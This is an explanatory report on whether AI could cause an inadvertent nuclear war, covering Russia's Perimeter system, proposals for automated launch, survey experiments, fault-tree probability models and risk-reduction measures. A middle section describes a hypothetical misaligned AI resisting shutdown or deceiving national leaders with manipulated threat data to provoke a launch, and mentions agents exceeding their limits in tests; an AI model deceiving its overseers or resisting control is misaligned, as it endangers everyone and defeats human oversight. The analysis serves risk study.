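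Testimony from a missile engineer, Viktor Surikov, may explain the disagreement. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records a 1993 interview in which he said that he and his subordinates had designed such a sensor trigger. According to Surikov, his superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who was probably chief of the general staff by then, rejected it on a trusted general's advice, and it "was never realized".

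If Surikov was right, some witnesses may have been describing a design that the military turned down. He should have known what became of his own work, though the record of his interview is only a summary based on the interviewer's notes. Blair also had good sources, including Russians who had operated the system. A few officers probably kept some part in the launch, but outsiders can't tell whether they would have had a real choice.

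### What is known about Perimeter today

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to keep Perimeter on combat alert. Thompson said in 2009 that it still existed but, as far as he understood, was not switched on. These statements may be compatible, because a military can keep a system ready without activating it.

Little firm information has emerged since. In 2020 President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, but The Moscow Times (2020), which covered the meeting, could cite only earlier reports about Perimeter. According to the investigative group Dossier Center, cited by the Russian news outlet Meduza (2025), someone activates the system before hostilities, and it shuts down if the leadership can still communicate. This largely matches Thompson's description.

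*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) notes that some media reports claim Perimeter now uses AI, but doesn't confirm them. The Soviet version, which followed fixed rules, is a precedent for automating part of a nuclear launch, but it doesn't show that Russia would trust the decision to software that learns from data.

### The case for an automatic response

Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer because it allowed Soviet leaders to wait when they received a doubtful warning, knowing the country could retaliate even if the attack was real and killed them. On this view, the system's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, which would help explain why they never told the Americans about it. Yarynich, however, told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity", since a retaliatory system can deter only an enemy who knows it exists.

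In 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a surprise attack might cripple the command system before the president could give an order. An enemy who knew that retaliation was automatic would have less reason to attack.

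The problem is real, but automation is only one way to deal with it. American submarines would probably survive a first strike, so the main weakness is the chain of people and communications links needed to send them the order to fire. A government could add command posts or improve communications. It could also let surviving officers give the order. According to Blair, the United States did this from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, when some commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. An officer might use this authority wrongly, but the decision stays with a person who can doubt what the instruments show.

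The risk also depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter was designed to act only after nuclear explosions, which are harder to mistake than a radar blip. A system that had to fire before enemy warheads landed would rely on the satellites and radars that have produced false alarms.

Automation might also make nuclear threats more believable. If two countries can destroy each other, using nuclear weapons would be close to suicide for either, so threats to use them are hard to believe. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In the same way, a leader could give up the ability to back down by leaving the launch to a computer, which would not take the consequences into account unless someone had programmed it to.

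Johnson suggests such a threat might also work because leaders may lose less face by backing away from a danger that nobody controls than by losing a contest of wills with a rival. But he warns that if nobody can stop the machine, war will follow whenever its conditions are met, even in circumstances its builders didn't foresee. An override would let leaders correct a mistake, but it would also weaken the threat, because the enemy could expect them to use it.

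### Testing automated threats on British MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which he threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO disobeyed. The launch was human-controlled in one version. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

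The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. The automated version of the threat included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence for the later experiments because a real system might have an override. Those experiments involved about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament that October. Each member of the public saw only one of the two nuclear threats, while the MPs saw both in random order.

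The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected risk of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

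The MPs' answers are the most relevant because MPs are closer to the people who would have to respond. Their answers are also the most puzzling. On average, they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both threats, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

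Automating the threat moved MPs' answers by only 0.18 of a point on a seven-point scale of support for defying Putin. Making the threat explicitly nuclear, with people still in control, moved them about twice as much. A leader could therefore gain more from an explicit nuclear threat than from an automated one, without giving a computer control of the weapons.

A real government would also have to convince its rivals that the system existed, whereas participants in the experiment simply learned that it did. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that persuading them would be extremely difficult, because a state would be very unlikely to share its software. If automated threats worked, states would also have a reason to bluff, so their rivals would have a reason to doubt them. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a threat may work even if the target is only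 partly convinced.

The results are weak evidence about Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, because Russia used automation in the story to protect a conquest, whereas the proposal is meant to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation for either purpose. They worry that it might tempt a government, particularly one that was losing a conventional war or feared an attack on its leaders.

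### When an automatic system is wrong

A fully automated system would have no officers to catch its mistakes. In the earlier invented example, two warning sensors that shared an AI gave a false alarm every ten years on average. Officers might dismiss that alarm, but a computer that launched missiles in response to every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake.

A system that waited for several kinds of evidence would make fewer errors, but the evidence might not be independent. A large conventional war could cause explosions, produce confusing sensor readings and cut communications with the leadership. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of nuclear attack from Perimeter as one of three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. The other two are a false alarm from an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

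An automated system can also repeat its builders' mistaken beliefs. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their view that the United States was aggressive, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. VRYAN could not launch weapons, so people still had a chance to question its results.

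An AI's speed would make its errors harder to correct. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Prices recovered, but a government could not recall missiles after launching them.

### Would leaders give up the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to give an AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Politicians who would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court judge are even less likely to let one decide on nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public outcry. Authoritarian leaders tend to guard their power even more closely, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch.

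The essay adds that militaries have little practical need for AI in this decision. In the 2026 war with Iran, American and Israeli forces used AI to track huge numbers of moving objects and select thousands of targets, but nuclear targets are usually large, and planners choose most of them in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is limited, because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret project.

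The political argument is convincing when leaders are alive and able to decide, but less so for a system like Perimeter, which would take over only after they were dead. Leaders would lose no power by approving such a system, and might even feel safer if it discouraged an enemy from trying to kill them. The essay's claim about authoritarian leaders therefore doesn't rule out systems like Perimeter, which an authoritarian state has already built.

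But Surikov's testimony supports the essay in another way. Soviet engineers could offer a trigger that needed no human decision after activation, and senior officials liked the idea, but the country's top military officer rejected it. If the account is accurate, even a military that feared a surprise attack and had already built most of an automatic system did not want to remove the human decision.

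Schwartz and Horowitz also think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, so they disagree with the essay mainly about the exceptions. A leader facing defeat may take risks that would seem absurd in peacetime. One who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine to an officer who could refuse an order or seize power. These cases are probably rare, but a single nuclear state that automated nuclear use would endanger the rest.

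The essay still warns that AI can mislead leaders and that it helps guide hypersonic weapons, which could give leaders less than ten minutes to respond to an attack. Lowther and McGiffin start from the same shortage of time but draw the opposite conclusion.

### An AI that acts against its operators' wishes

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that people could lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves, and that a race between the United States and China could lead both to neglect safety. They treat this loss of control as a separate danger from nuclear war. To start a nuclear war, a misaligned AI would need some reason to bring about a launch and a way to do it.

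An AI might have a reason to launch nuclear weapons even if it didn't hate humanity. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks because people are trying to shut it down, and a real system might also come to treat human control as an obstacle to its goals. Or it might pursue an ordinary goal it was given, such as helping its country win a war, with too little regard for the risk. Rendall and colleagues note that an AI that is less than superintelligent could overlook things that people grasp intuitively.

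The strongest argument that such an AI could succeed is that it could persuade the people who already have the authority and means to launch, without having to control a missile itself. A highly capable AI that helped prepare their information might convince them that an enemy was about to attack, or that nuclear use was their least bad option. The resulting order would be genuine, so safeguards against an unauthorised launch would not stop it.

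Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, considers a false warning harder to guard against than a malfunction or an unauthorised launch attempt, because the whole system would behave as it would in a real attack. He was not writing about AI, but an AI that deceived a president would be exploiting the problem he considers harder.

AI Frontiers reports that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. But believing a fake image is very different from ordering a nuclear strike, and none of these cases involved an AI pursuing a plan of its own.

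### Why it would be difficult

A misaligned AI would face most of the same obstacles as a human intruder, including partly separate networks and officers who can check a warning against sensor data that has not passed through the AI. If the AI tried to influence leaders gradually during a long crisis, more advisers would have time to disagree. If people discovered the deception, they would probably shut the system down.

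In 2026 tests, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) sometimes went beyond the limits they were given. These tests are weak evidence about whether an AI could launch nuclear weapons, because they involved ordinary computer systems and no launch crews, nuclear codes or independent warning sensors.

The AI would also be at risk, because a large nuclear war could destroy its computers and the electricity, spare parts and people that keep them running. An AI clever enough to manipulate a nuclear-armed state would probably understand this. If it wanted to survive or gain power, it would have good reason to prevent a nuclear war.

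This reply is fairly strong against the idea that an AI would start a nuclear war to take over the world, at least while machines depend on people to keep them running. It is weaker if the AI has a goal that doesn't require its own survival, or if it expects a limited strike and misjudges the response. It also fails if the AI never intends a war. For example, an AI that exaggerated a threat to win support for some other policy could push leaders towards a launch.

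An AI therefore seems very unlikely to launch nuclear weapons directly if the safeguards that governments describe are in place. It is harder to rule out an AI deceiving people into launching them. Independent sensor data could expose the deception, as they could a malfunction or a hacker's false warning, unless officers relied on the same AI to interpret the data.

A state that had automated its launch system with modern AI would have removed many of these obstacles itself. A misaligned system with the authority to fire would not have to deceive anyone. Rendall and colleagues fear that competition over AI could encourage such automation, especially in weaker states that are losing ground. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement against automated launch, which signatories would also write into their domestic law. They admit that compliance would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible,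 to verify, but think a government would face worse consequences for breaking the rule if it had formally promised to follow it.

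## How likely is a nuclear war started this way?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an AI fault will start a nuclear war. The most detailed public model gives a median estimate of just under 1 per cent a year for an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, with a range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Specialists and forecasters who answered a survey in 2024 gave much lower figures. None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI, although the models show which steps AI could make more or less likely.

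### From false alarms to a yearly rate

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an accident into the events that must combine to cause it. It is useful for accidents that have never happened, because some of the smaller events have happened often enough to count. Barrett and colleagues drew one for inadvertent nuclear war, based on the stages in which the United States reviews alarms. In their tree, a false alarm has to be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers have to pass it up to the president, and the president has to order a launch. They multiplied the yearly number of such alarms by the chance of each later step, then added the results for the different routes to war.

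The alarm figures are American counts from 1977 to 1983. There were 999 low-level alarms in those seven years, between 43 and 255 each year. Officers held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian systems produced alarms at similar rates, and that these rates had changed little by 2013. They had no newer figures because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

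They treated crises separately. They put the most likely rate at one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 every 50 years, and assumed each would last 13 to 30 days. Crises would then take up less than one day a year on average but account for about half of the total risk. In calm periods, only an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference could reach the president, but in a crisis a low-level alarm could too if nobody had explained it in time. There were more than a hundred low-level alarms in an average year.

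Whether officers can explain an alarm depends on how long they have. Barrett and colleagues assumed that it takes about three and a half minutes on average, and that a few alarms take much longer. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained after a given time is then

e^(−minutes ÷ 3.5)

where e is about 2.718. They gave American leaders about 20 minutes to decide on an apparent attack by land-based missiles, which is more generous than most other estimates. Only 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be unexplained by then. For submarine-launched missiles, the Americans would have a little over three minutes, and about 40 per cent of alarms would be unexplained. Russian leaders would have almost no time in that case, so nearly every alarm would still be open when they had to decide.

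Analysts disagree about whether a leader would ever believe an alarm in peacetime, so Barrett and colleagues calculated the risk under both assumptions. The table shows their estimates of the yearly chance of an inadvertent US–Russian war.

| | Alarms can cause a launch at any time | Alarms can cause a launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

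The means are higher than the medians because a few very high results pull up the average.

A small yearly risk adds up. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, use a standard formula for the chance of at least one war over a longer period, if the yearly rate stays the same:

1 − e^(−rate × years)

At 0.9 per cent a year, the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war within a century would be about 59 per cent. At the ends of the range, 0.02 and 7 per cent a year, it would be 2 per cent and 99.9 per cent. That spread is too wide to be much use as a forecast, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the exact values less weight than the ranges and trends.

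### What drives the estimate

The most questionable input is the chance that a leader launches after a false alarm reaches them. Barrett and colleagues used an average of one in two during a crisis and one in three in calm periods. If the true chance were one in 100, the mean estimate would be between 33 and 50 times lower. Someone who thinks leaders are very reluctant to launch can therefore accept the rest of the model and still reject its results.

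Barrett and colleagues found that the estimate also depended heavily on the time available, the number of serious alarms and the share of apparent attacks that seem to come from submarines. Nuclear terrorism mattered much less, even though they were very unsure how likely it was. Top leaders were at least ten times more likely to receive a false warning from an ordinary false alarm than from a terrorist bomb mistaken for an enemy attack.

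Barrett and colleagues found that reducing the number of ordinary false alarms, as AI might do by making warning systems more accurate, lowered the estimated risk less than proportionally. This was because their statistical method estimated how often an alarm would reach the president partly from the number that had been stopped earlier, so fewer alarms meant less evidence that officers could stop them. In a real warning centre, officers who saw fewer false alarms would have less practice at stopping them, which could have a similar effect.

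### Other routes to war

False alarms are only one way a nuclear war could begin. Barrett's 2016 RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, also includes fault trees for the escalation of a conventional war and for a mistaken response by Perimeter, but gives no probabilities.

In the escalation tree, a conventional war near Russia grows to involve both American and Russian forces. The United States does something it doesn't expect to provoke a nuclear response, such as bombing a command post, and Russia uses a small nuclear weapon. The war then has to escalate again before anyone launches the large missiles. The Perimeter tree requires something like a nuclear explosion and a communications failure at about the same time, during a crisis in which Russian leaders have activated the system.

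The explosion could come from a meteor. Barrett cites a finding that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton, and that American satellites identified one over the Pacific in 1990 as a possible nuclear event. Few will explode near Moscow, and even fewer will do so during a crisis when the telephones have also failed. A fault tree shows how many unlikely events have to happen together.

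Baum and colleagues tried to list every important route and arrived at 14 scenarios, in three groups:

- In six of them, a state deliberately strikes first because it feels threatened. The threat comes from a war it is fighting, a war it is supporting or a crisis without fighting, and the escalation is either intended or unintended.
- Four begin with a nuclear explosion that another state mistakes for an attack. The cause is an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist group's home-made bomb, or an accident at home or abroad.
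- Four are false alarms, caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a research rocket, human error or a technical fault.

This list has no separate branch for AI, but AI could affect many of the branches it does have. Faulty warning software would count as a technical fault, while an analyst's misplaced trust in a chatbot would be closer to human error. Bad advice during a war could lead to unintended escalation. This overlap is one reason nobody can simply add an "AI risk" to the earlier estimates.

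Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to calculate a total probability of nuclear war. They wrote that this would take considerable guesswork and that the answer would probably be quite mistaken. Historians disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. Some think many came very close, while others think none has since 1945.

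They do describe an earlier calculation by Martin Hellman for a crisis like that of 1962. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. Elsewhere Hellman put the risk of a US–Russian war from all causes at roughly 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is almost as high, so at least one of the two estimates is probably wrong.

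### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask specialists and skilled forecasters. In 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, by Williams, Karger and colleagues, reported a survey of 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5 per cent among the specialists and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent.

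These answers cover all causes of nuclear war. The survey also asked about different kinds of nuclear explosion before 2030, not counting tests.

| Kind of explosion | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% |

Williams and colleagues used Barrett and colleagues' definitions, so the row for inadvertent explosions can be compared with the model. Spread over the years to 2030, the specialists' estimate is about 0.2 per cent a year and the superforecasters' is about 0.02 per cent. The model's median is about four times the specialists' figure and about 50 times the superforecasters', even though both groups were asked about every nuclear-armed state.

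The specialists thought a launch by mistaken leaders was about as likely as a deliberate one, while the superforecasters thought it was one-fifth as likely. This disagreement matters because AI seems more likely to mislead a leader than to fire a weapon itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study of a similar kind, treats disagreement among forecasters as a sign of how uncertain a forecast is. By that standard these forecasts are very uncertain, since the middle half of the specialists' answers to the main question ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

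It is hard to know which group to believe, because superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved much sooner, and nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars. Earlier surveys don't settle the matter either. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome even if the estimate was right.

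The survey's closest measure of the risk from AI was a question about policies. The median specialist thought that AI risk assessments would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, about as much as fail-safe reviews, and the median superforecaster thought 7 per cent. This suggests that the specialists attributed a substantial share of the risk to AI, but it doesn't show how large a share, because no policy would remove all of the danger. They also answered in mid-2024, when there was less public evidence of AI in military work.

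Most judgements published since then are in words rather than numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that AI is "somewhat likely" to make a war between great powers more probable through its effects on smaller conflicts, though better warning and communication might offset this. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, expected AI to have a significant effect on the risk of accidental war, but was also unsure whether it would raise or lower that risk.

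### An example with AI

A small model can show how AI might reduce one part of the risk and raise the total. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose there are 0.1 serious false alarms a year, or one every ten years. The world is in a crisis 5 per cent of the time, leaders launch in response to 10 per cent of the alarms that occur in a crisis, and they never launch in calm periods. The yearly rate of inadvertent war is then

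0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which comes to about 5 per cent over a century.

Suppose AI improves the sensors and halves the number of false alarms. If nothing else changed, the risk would halve as well. But leaders might also be more willing to act on an alarm, because they trust the new system or because AI has already changed how they see the crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information. If AI tripled the chance that leaders act on an alarm, the risk would be 50 per cent higher than before, even with half as many false alarms.

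| Case | Serious false alarms a year | Share that occur in a crisis | Chance of launch | Yearly rate | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 0.0005 | 5% |
| AI halves false alarms | 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 0.00025 | 2.5% |
| AI also triples the chance of launch | 0.05 | 5% | 30% | 0.00075 | 7% |
| The remaining alarms also cluster in crises | 0.05 | 25% | 30% | 0.00375 | 31% |

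In this model, AI makes the world safer only if it reduces false alarms by a larger factor than it increases the chance that leaders act on them. A military could measure its false alarms fairly well, but it would find it much harder to measure what a president would do. It might therefore see that false alarms had fallen without noticing that leaders had become more likely to act on them.

The last row shows the risk if alarms are more common during crises rather than spread evenly over time. Crises bring unusual troop movements, missile exercises and perhaps jamming, which an AI trained mainly on peacetime data might misread. With the same total number of alarms, the risk would be five times as high if a quarter of them occurred in crises instead of a twentieth.

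The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that calm periods are completely safe. Calm periods make up 95 per cent of the time, so if leaders launched after 1 per cent of the alarms in those periods, the rate without AI would nearly triple, to about 0.00145 a year.

### Are such numbers worth having?

Critics of these models can point to how little data they use. Barrett and colleagues had seven years of alarm counts from one country and a single case of a leader considering a launch. Since there has been no inadvertent nuclear war, they could only check whether their estimate was consistent with that. They calculated that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, would justify rejecting an estimate above about 8 per cent a year. The same calculation up to 2026 gives about 6 per cent. So even an appalling yearly risk of 5 per cent is consistent with the record.

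The historical frequency of nuclear war is also a poor guide if used directly. One nuclear war in the first 72 years of nuclear weapons suggests a rate of one in 72 per year, but Baum and colleagues point out that the Second World War began before nuclear weapons existed, and that nobody could retaliate in kind when the United States used them.

The events may also depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues assumed that alarms arrive at random and that most of their inputs are unrelated. But a crisis may cause alarms, and an alarm may deepen a crisis. Modern AI adds another link if the same software both raises an alarm and advises on the response. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent would then understate the risk.

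Secrecy makes the likelihood even harder to estimate, because outsiders must guess how Russian procedures work and may not update their models when conditions change. Barrett notes that Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015. American alarm counts from around 1980 are a poor guide to how Russian officers would have judged a radar signal during that period.

People who refuse to use numbers still have to make assumptions, and a model makes those assumptions visible. A reader who disagrees with the launch probability in Barrett and colleagues' paper can substitute another and recalculate the risk. That is much harder with a statement that the risk is "low". In October 2026, Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* and Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* both covered a study in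 *The Lancet*, a medical journal. Common Dreams quoted a judgement that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low". The alarming headlines and the reassuring phrase could both be right, but they don't show whether "low" means one in 20 or one in 10,000.

Williams and colleagues give an example of the harm that vague statements of probability can do. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

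Numbers can also mislead, because they make the risk seem better understood than it is. The models are most useful for comparing risks and finding the step on which the answer depends, and the figure most people want, the chance of a war this century, is the one they are least useful for estimating.

### A maximum acceptable risk

If governments could calculate the risk, they could also agree to limit it. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states set a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. A state could use AI however it liked in its command system, as long as the whole system stayed within the limit.

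Saltini and Pan take the idea from nuclear power regulation. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. A 1975 study calculated the chances of different reactor accidents, and regulators used such calculations more widely after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. By 1986, they had set a benchmark that a reactor should release a large amount of radioactive material less than once in a million years on average. This approach left engineers freer to choose how to meet the goal. Saltini and Pan think it would suit AI because the technology changes too quickly for a fixed list of rules and nuclear-armed states will use it in different ways.

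Analysts would test a system by drawing an event tree, which starts with a fault and traces what could happen next. Saltini and Pan use the example of an AI that invents threat data. A backup system might correct the data automatically, or operators might catch the error by comparing the data with the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data reach the people who recommend a strike. The risk from this fault is the chance that every safeguard fails, and the analysts would add up the risks from all the faults they could think of.

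The limit would be hard to meet, as an example with made-up numbers shows. If an AI produced false threat data once a year, and three independent safeguards each missed one error in 100, a launch would follow about once in a million years. That is ten times the limit of once in 10 million years. If one error in 10,000 got past all three safeguards for a shared reason, such as reliance on the same software, a launch would follow about once in 10,000 years, which is a thousand times the limit.

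No government could prove by experience that it met such a standard, because it would need about 30 million years without a launch to be 95 per cent confident. Power station regulators have the same problem with very rare accidents, but they can inspect the plant and study pumps and valves that fail fairly often. Nuclear command has fewer such parts, and it depends most on a leader in a situation that has almost never occurred. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods have trouble with human and organisational failures.

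A limit would also need to define clearly what it covers. Saltini and Pan write about accidental launch, but in their example people act on false information, which is closer to inadvertent war. A government that applied the limit only to technical failures might meet it with good locks on its weapons and still have a dangerous warning system. The states would have to decide whether the limit applies to each of them or to all nine together. If each of the nine were at the limit, their combined risk would be about one in 1.1 million a year.

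An international promise to meet this number would therefore be even harder to check than a promise of human control. A rival would need to see the event trees, the test results and the secret systems behind them, and would still have to accept someone's estimate of how a president behaves. The proposal makes more sense within a government, where officials would have to write down how each AI fault could lead to a launch and could then remove the AI or add a safeguard where protection was weakest. Saltini and Pan suggest a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, which would be somewhat easier to apply. A military could run its old and new warning systems on the same events and compare their errors, although this would not show how the new system changed its leaders' trust.

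Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may decide that even one in 10 million is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promising human control is not enough.

### Lower alert and more time

In the models, keeping missiles on lower alert and giving leaders longer to decide both reduce the risk without requiring better software. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of each.

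For lower alert, they used Podvig's suggestion that countries secretly take their forces off alert part of the time. An enemy would never know when, so it could not plan an attack around those periods. To give leaders more time, the United States and Russia could keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The table shows the median yearly chance of inadvertent war under each measure.

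| Measure | Alarms can cause a launch at any time | Alarms can cause a launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country on lower alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries on lower alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One country keeps its submarines back | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries keep their submarines back | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The results for lower alert follow almost directly from Barrett and colleagues' assumption that a false alarm could not cause a launch while forces were on lower alert. Halving the time on full alert therefore roughly halves the risk. The submarine results are more informative. In the version where only a crisis is dangerous, moving both countries' submarines reduces the risk tenfold, because most of the danger in that version comes from alarms that officers have no time to explain. These comparisons are probably more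 trustworthy than the percentages, since a mistake about how readily leaders launch would affect every row.

Extra time would also help against an AI fault, as long as officers used it to check the software against separate sensor data.

Leaders could go further and refuse to launch until a warhead had exploded. They would then recognize an ordinary false alarm when no explosion followed. They could still blame the wrong party for an explosion, for example if terrorists had set off a bomb, but according to Barrett and colleagues' figures this is much rarer than a false alarm.

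All of these measures could weaken deterrence. Baum and colleagues note that many people believe high alert discourages an attack, because the enemy expects an immediate response. The best alert level therefore depends on whether a deliberate attack or a mistaken launch is more likely. If one country learned to detect when the other's forces were off alert, it might be tempted to strike then. A country that had promised to keep its submarines away could also bring them back for a surprise attack. To show it was keeping the promise, it would have to reveal something about where they were, which would make them easier to destroy.

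Barrett adds that a government that seemed very worried about nuclear war might invite nuclear threats from its rivals. But he suggests the United States could reassure Russia by letting it put launch sensors on or near American missile silos. Russian officers would then have another way to check a warning, and the United States would not have to take any weapons off alert.

None of these models estimates how much lowering alert would weaken deterrence. In the invented example without AI, lowering alert half the time would prevent an average of one inadvertent war every 4,000 years. If it also raised the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 in 4,000, the world would be less safe. Nobody can measure such a small change in an enemy's intentions, so the models can't show whether lower alert would make the world safer. But they suggest that supporters of high alert should share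 the burden of proof, because keeping missiles ready to launch is also risky.

Participants in the 2024 survey rated a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk during a crisis above the five other general policies they considered. The median specialist expected it to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 15 per cent. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of the same research, participants thought the network was more important than ending the American president's sole authority to launch or promising not to use nuclear weapons first. The specialists gave the network only a 15 per cent chance of being built, rising to 25 per cent if a non-profit group had $500 million to campaign for it.

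## Would such a war threaten humanity's survival?

A large nuclear war could kill billions of people, most of them through famine, but it probably would not kill everyone. Whether the survivors could rebuild is much less certain. A single mistaken launch would do far less harm unless it led to more launches, and nobody can say how likely that is, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other.

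Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for possible use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles on high alert, and a mistaken order would probably launch these first. Nearly all of them were American or Russian. France and Britain keep smaller numbers on high alert, and China and India may have begun to do so occasionally.

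The United States and Russia together own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, so the largest possible nuclear war would be between them. The world total is still falling, but only because these two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year. These figures are outsiders' estimates, and they became harder to check when New START expired without a replacement in February 2026. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it had also been a source of official data.

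### From one launch to a large war

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by Congress, describes nuclear wars of four sizes: a single explosion, a regional war with 150 warheads, and exchanges of 400 and 2,000 warheads between major powers. In principle, an AI fault could start a war of any of these sizes.

A single missile would leave the target country's forces almost intact. The United States or Russia could wait to see whether more missiles followed and still retaliate hours or days later, because some of its submarines would survive. It could also hear an explanation from the government that launched the missile, which would have strong reason to admit a mistake immediately. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line for emergencies since 1963.

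A launch ordered in response to a false warning of an all-out attack would probably be much larger. The other government's sensors would then correctly detect a real attack, so its safeguards against false alarms would not stop it from retaliating.

Fear of losing weapons on the ground could also turn a small launch into a large one. Tegmark cites an estimate that submarine-launched missiles could destroy most silos within 7 to 13 minutes. A leader who saw one missile and suspected more would follow might fire the silo-based missiles before they were destroyed.

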